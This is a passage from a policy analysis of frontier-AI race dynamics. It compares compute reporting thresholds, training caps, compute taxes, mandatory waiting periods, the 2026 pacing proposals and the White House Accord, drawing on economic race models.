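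If the finder tells only a regulator, its rivals' plans do not change unless the news leaks. The regulator learns that models may soon improve much faster than expected from their compute. It can ask for a medium-sized run to test the curve, find out privately whether other developers have the same method, and require safety work before anyone uses the method at full scale. However, a sudden new rule could alert rivals that someone had made a discovery. If the regulator has no power to act, the finder will go ahead as if it had told nobody.

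The effects of keeping the method secret depend on the size of the developer that found it. A larger developer would have a big enough lead to be very cautious, but nobody outside could check whether it was. A smaller one would be almost level with a rival that believed itself well ahead. The rival would have no reason to hurry until the new model appeared, and might then react sharply. This would also weaken any agreement between them, because each would realise that it could no longer judge a competitor's strength from its compute. Others may match the advantage within a year or two, since at 10^25 operations it equals a little over a year of progress in methods at the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, or nearly two years at a threefold rate. Larsen and colleagues warn that methods a company has discovered but not used can also leak or be stolen, which would have the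 same effects as publication, but without any preparation.

Confidential disclosure is therefore the better first step if the regulator or evaluator can keep the method secret and delay the full-scale run. The developer that found the method could later publish the capability level its new model reached, so that governments and the public could prepare, without revealing the method. Publishing the method makes more sense if the other leading developers have already found it, since outside safety researchers could then study it and the leaders would learn nothing new. Even then, publication would make it cheaper for everyone else to enter the field.

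## What follows for rules on compute

A regulator can find out how much compute a developer plans to use before training begins, because compute is easy to count and developers have to reserve it in advance. A compute rule can therefore apply before anyone has built a dangerous model, when there is nothing yet to test. But the rule limits capability only as well as compute predicts it. As developers learn to get more capability from each operation, a fixed compute limit allows stronger models.

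### Reporting thresholds in current law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The Act's preamble justifies this early notice on the grounds that developers allocate compute in advance, so they know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. Providers must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also change the threshold or apply the duties to a model below it.

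The United States has no federal threshold in force. A presidential order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. The president's message to Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, describes a further duty to report when foreign customers use American cloud services to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and its entry in the policy database AGORA, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, lists it as defunct.

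California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. Developers must publish a report with each new model above the threshold, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A White House proposal would override state AI laws, but according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), it had not become law by July 2026.

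A reporting threshold does little to slow a race, because the paperwork costs far less than the training run. It mainly gives the regulator early warning, and that warning disappears as algorithms improve and capable models need less compute. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Kaplan, so they fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. That count includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN notes. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it would still cover any of these models that took more than 10^25 operations.

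### The case against a fixed number

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, predicted this kind of failure in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Falcon, a 180-billion-parameter model from 2023, did worse on standard tests than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model released the next year. Better data, further training and more computation when answering can all improve a model while adding little to its training compute. Hooker recommended thresholds that change as the field develops, and measures of risk that combine compute with other evidence.

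Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a narrower use of compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Regulators would use it as a first filter to choose which models to examine, then use tests of those models to decide what their developers must do. A filter can misjudge some models and still be useful if it catches those at the frontier. The Claude figures show that a filter set at 10^26 no longer catches frontier models reliably. Lowering it would catch more of them, but regulators would also have to examine more harmless models.

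Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why a fixed threshold works at first and then stops working. As hardware and algorithms improve, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. They call this the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The same improvements let each developer achieve more with its existing budget, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach a new capability first, and others follow with less compute.

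A compute threshold can catch the first model with a dangerous capability but miss later models that reach it with less compute. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a capability that first took 10^26 operations will take 10^25 about 15 months later. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments use this interval to build defences, and that the leading developers share what they learn about the risks. Some capabilities take little compute from the start, so governments would have no such interval to prepare. AlphaFold took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3, and similar biological tools could help someone design a weapon.

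### A cap on training runs

A cap forbids any training run above a set size. Suppose governments set the cap at 10^26 operations and enforce it perfectly. The table shows the effective compute this cap would allow, meaning the number of operations today's methods would need to get the same result. The last column gives the cap that would keep capability at today's level.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute after one year | Effective compute after two years | Cap needed after two years to hold capability steady |
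|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 6 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 50 times | 5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^22 |

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is six, and the top of their range is 50. At the central estimate, if a compute cap were binding from the start and methods kept improving at the same rate, capability would still grow at a little over half its previous speed.

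Governments could instead lower the cap every year, but they would need to forecast improvements in methods, which scaling laws don't predict. Suppose they assume a sixfold gain each year and cut the cap to a sixth each year. If the true annual gain is threefold, the largest legal run after two years has a quarter of the effective compute it had at the start, so developers could not legally rebuild their largest existing models. If the true annual gain is fiftyfold, that run has about 70 times the effective compute it had at the start. A lower cap also applies to smaller computing clusters, which are more numerous and easier to hide.

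A binding cap also shifts competition toward finding better methods, because once the leading developers can all afford the largest legal run, extra chips no longer make that run bigger. Luck matters more in the search for methods, and in the models of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a larger role for luck usually makes a race safer. But developers can keep their methods secret, so one could obey the cap and still surprise its rivals.

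A cap on single training runs also lets a developer use the rest of its chips for experiments, synthetic data and more copies of its models. Regulators could close that gap by limiting the share of compute that goes to capability research. Anthropic has published how it divides its compute and expects that division to change if developers coordinate on pacing, so such figures could help outsiders check whether a slowdown is real. A limit on the share would still not control how much developers learn from each experiment.

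### Raising the price of compute

A government could tax compute instead of capping it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask when this would make a race safer. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so this is the contest formula with performance in place of spending. Performance follows a scaling law:

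p = B × Xp^β

Xp is the compute spent on performance. The odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

where Xs is the compute spent on safety. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, a higher price makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. A tax reduces spending on both performance and safety research, so it helps only if slower progress in performance reduces the danger by more than the loss of safety research increases it.

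Suppose α and β are both 0.5, each developer has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, and a tax leads each to buy half as much compute but divide it in the same proportions. The chance of avoiding disaster rises to 83 per cent if θ is 1.5 but falls to 77 per cent if θ is 0.5. A government would therefore need to know how safety scales to tell whether the tax would help. Jensen and colleagues point out that researchers have studied this far less than how performance scales.

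Even when the tax makes disaster less likely, better algorithms can more than cancel its benefit. If θ is 1.5 and new methods make compute six times as productive for performance but do nothing for safety, the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 80 to 51 per cent at the same spending. Restoring it through the tax alone would mean cutting each developer's compute purchases to 1/216 of their former level, because the tax also shrinks safety research. Moving compute from performance to safety would be far more efficient.

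Even keeping the cost of a given capability constant would require a steep tax on chips. Methods that improve sixfold a year cut that cost to a sixth each year, and Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. To offset both, the ratio of a chip's taxed price to its untaxed price would have to grow about 8.5-fold every year.

Charging developers different prices has other effects. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidized developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can raise the risk. Helping a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually reduces the risk, while helping one that is only slightly more careful often increases it. Their model doesn't let developers enter or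 leave the race, so it can't be used to tell whether a tax would keep newcomers out.

### Waiting periods and the 2026 pacing proposals

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive made a similar call in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that developers should improve capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up.

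Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for legislation in November. He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. His outline has five parts, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises as follows:

- Developers assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release.
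- Government or licensed outside testers examine models and can block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- Developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Developers may not train or deploy models beyond set levels of capability until safety and security have made matching gains.

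The rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Unlike a compute threshold, most of the rules depend on what a model can do, so better algorithms would not loosen them automatically. But someone would have to measure capability reliably, and developers cannot measure it precisely until they have trained the model.

Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment, a gap that The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes to the pressure of competition. The wait does not stop research, because staff can carry on with the tools they already have. Its cost in progress therefore depends on how much the new model would have helped. If it would make research k times as fast, a wait of W days costs W × (1 − 1/k) days of progress:

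| Length of wait | Progress lost if the new model doubles research speed | Progress lost if it makes research ten times as fast | Most generations possible in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7 days | 13 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 30 days | 54 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 45 days | 81 days | 4 |

The Straits Times reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Researchers would still have older models during the wait, so the middle column overstates what they would lose today. The wait would matter more as AI took over more of the research, which is when Amodei wants a speed limit. The wait would also make winning slightly less valuable, because a developer that finished first could not immediately use its model to extend its lead.

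The wait limits how often a developer can make an improvement, but not the size of the improvement. A developer might make fewer, larger improvements, or divide one into several that each fall short of "significantly more capable". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the voluntary version of the wait hopelessly short. He supposes that AI might need six more generations once it can improve itself, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

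A company or country that holds back alone also loses part of its lead. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the US lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. If each 90-day wait set US developers back 45 days and Chinese developers did not slow down, four waits would use up a six-month lead.

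In Gan's two-country model, if the follower keeps racing, a delay before the leader can use its newest AI model for research lowers the leader's own risk of catastrophe but raises the world's. Most of the delay comes late in development, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous level of capability. Reserving a minimum amount of compute for other uses spreads the delay more evenly. Slowing the follower, by restricting its research or the flow of knowledge to it, gives the leader more time. The September essay accordingly paired restraint with export controls and talks with China.

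### What the White House Accord requires

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes another approach. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies that train frontier models should monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent auditor should also assess them. A committee of independent directors should oversee the process and make sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

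None of the four layers limits compute or speed. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In Gan's model of three racing companies, the Accord can lower the risk but leaves each company's reward for speed almost unchanged. If audits made safety research more productive, companies would respond to the lower risk by racing faster, which would cancel 26 to 34 per cent of the benefit. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding, but each company would still choose its own speed. The model does not cover how well the monitoring would work.

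### Whether the rules protect the leading companies

Companies that call for regulation are suspected of wanting to keep competitors out. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Amodei had acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation attracts that accusation.

The objection is plausible for any rule with a large fixed cost, because a newcomer has less revenue to cover it. But the same cost can also reduce racing. In the earlier contest with an uncertain technology, a higher cost of entry kept the second firm out and cut total spending by two-thirds. The large subsidy in Jensen and colleagues' model similarly makes the race safer by leaving one developer without serious rivals. A government that accepted this tradeoff would get less racing but a more powerful incumbent, and customers would probably pay more.

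A rule that applies only near the frontier spares small companies until they get close to it, and a waiting period hurts the company with the best model most. A capability limit can even help companies that are behind, because they can catch up while the leader waits. Rules that let officials or licensed testers block training are more open to abuse, since established companies may have more influence over how the tests work.

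Amodei has also argued against two provisions that would favour established companies. He wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and he opposes exempting companies from liability for harm because they followed the rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), but doubts that liability alone would give companies the right incentives.

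### Rushing to a threshold, or stopping just below it

If crossing a published threshold brings burdensome duties, developers have a reason to stop just short of it. Economists call the resulting clustering bunching. In France, where several labour rules begin at 50 employees, unusually many firms have 49. In theory, developers would also cluster at a strict cap, as in the all-pay auction where both sides always spent exactly the limit.

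A company will redesign a product to fit under a limit when access to a large market depends on it. The clearest evidence from AI concerns chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with that speed cut from 600 to 400. It later made the H800 in the same way, and DeepSeek used H800s to train the model underlying R1. The government tightened the rule in October 2023.

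Evidence for bunching in training runs is much weaker. Many Claude models fell below California's threshold, but in many cases they used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations, according to an Anthropic passage quoted by backslashN. A company trying to avoid the threshold would be more likely to stop just under it, so efficient methods are the simpler explanation. The duties are also light enough that few developers would accept a weaker model to avoid them. A binding cap or a long mandatory delay would give them a much stronger reason to do so.

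Developers may instead hurry if a rule treats existing models more leniently than new ones. The EU gave general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 two more years to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days after the cutoff, so it evidently did not think the extra time was worth rushing for. But one release is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a ban on new training, where missing the date could set them back years.

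Limits of the kind Pachocki proposed could cause a different rush. If every developer must stop at a known level of loss until it meets a safety milestone, each may race to that level and then wait. Suppose the leader gets there three months before its rival, and both need six months of safety work that they can do only with the new model. If each may continue when it finishes that work, the leader keeps its three-month lead. If regulators instead let both resume on the same date, the lead disappears, and in most of the race models developers compete hardest when they are even. Letting each developer continue as soon as it meets the milestone avoids this and rewards good safety research. But it also rewards a developer that declares success too soon, so outside evaluators would have to decide when the work is done.
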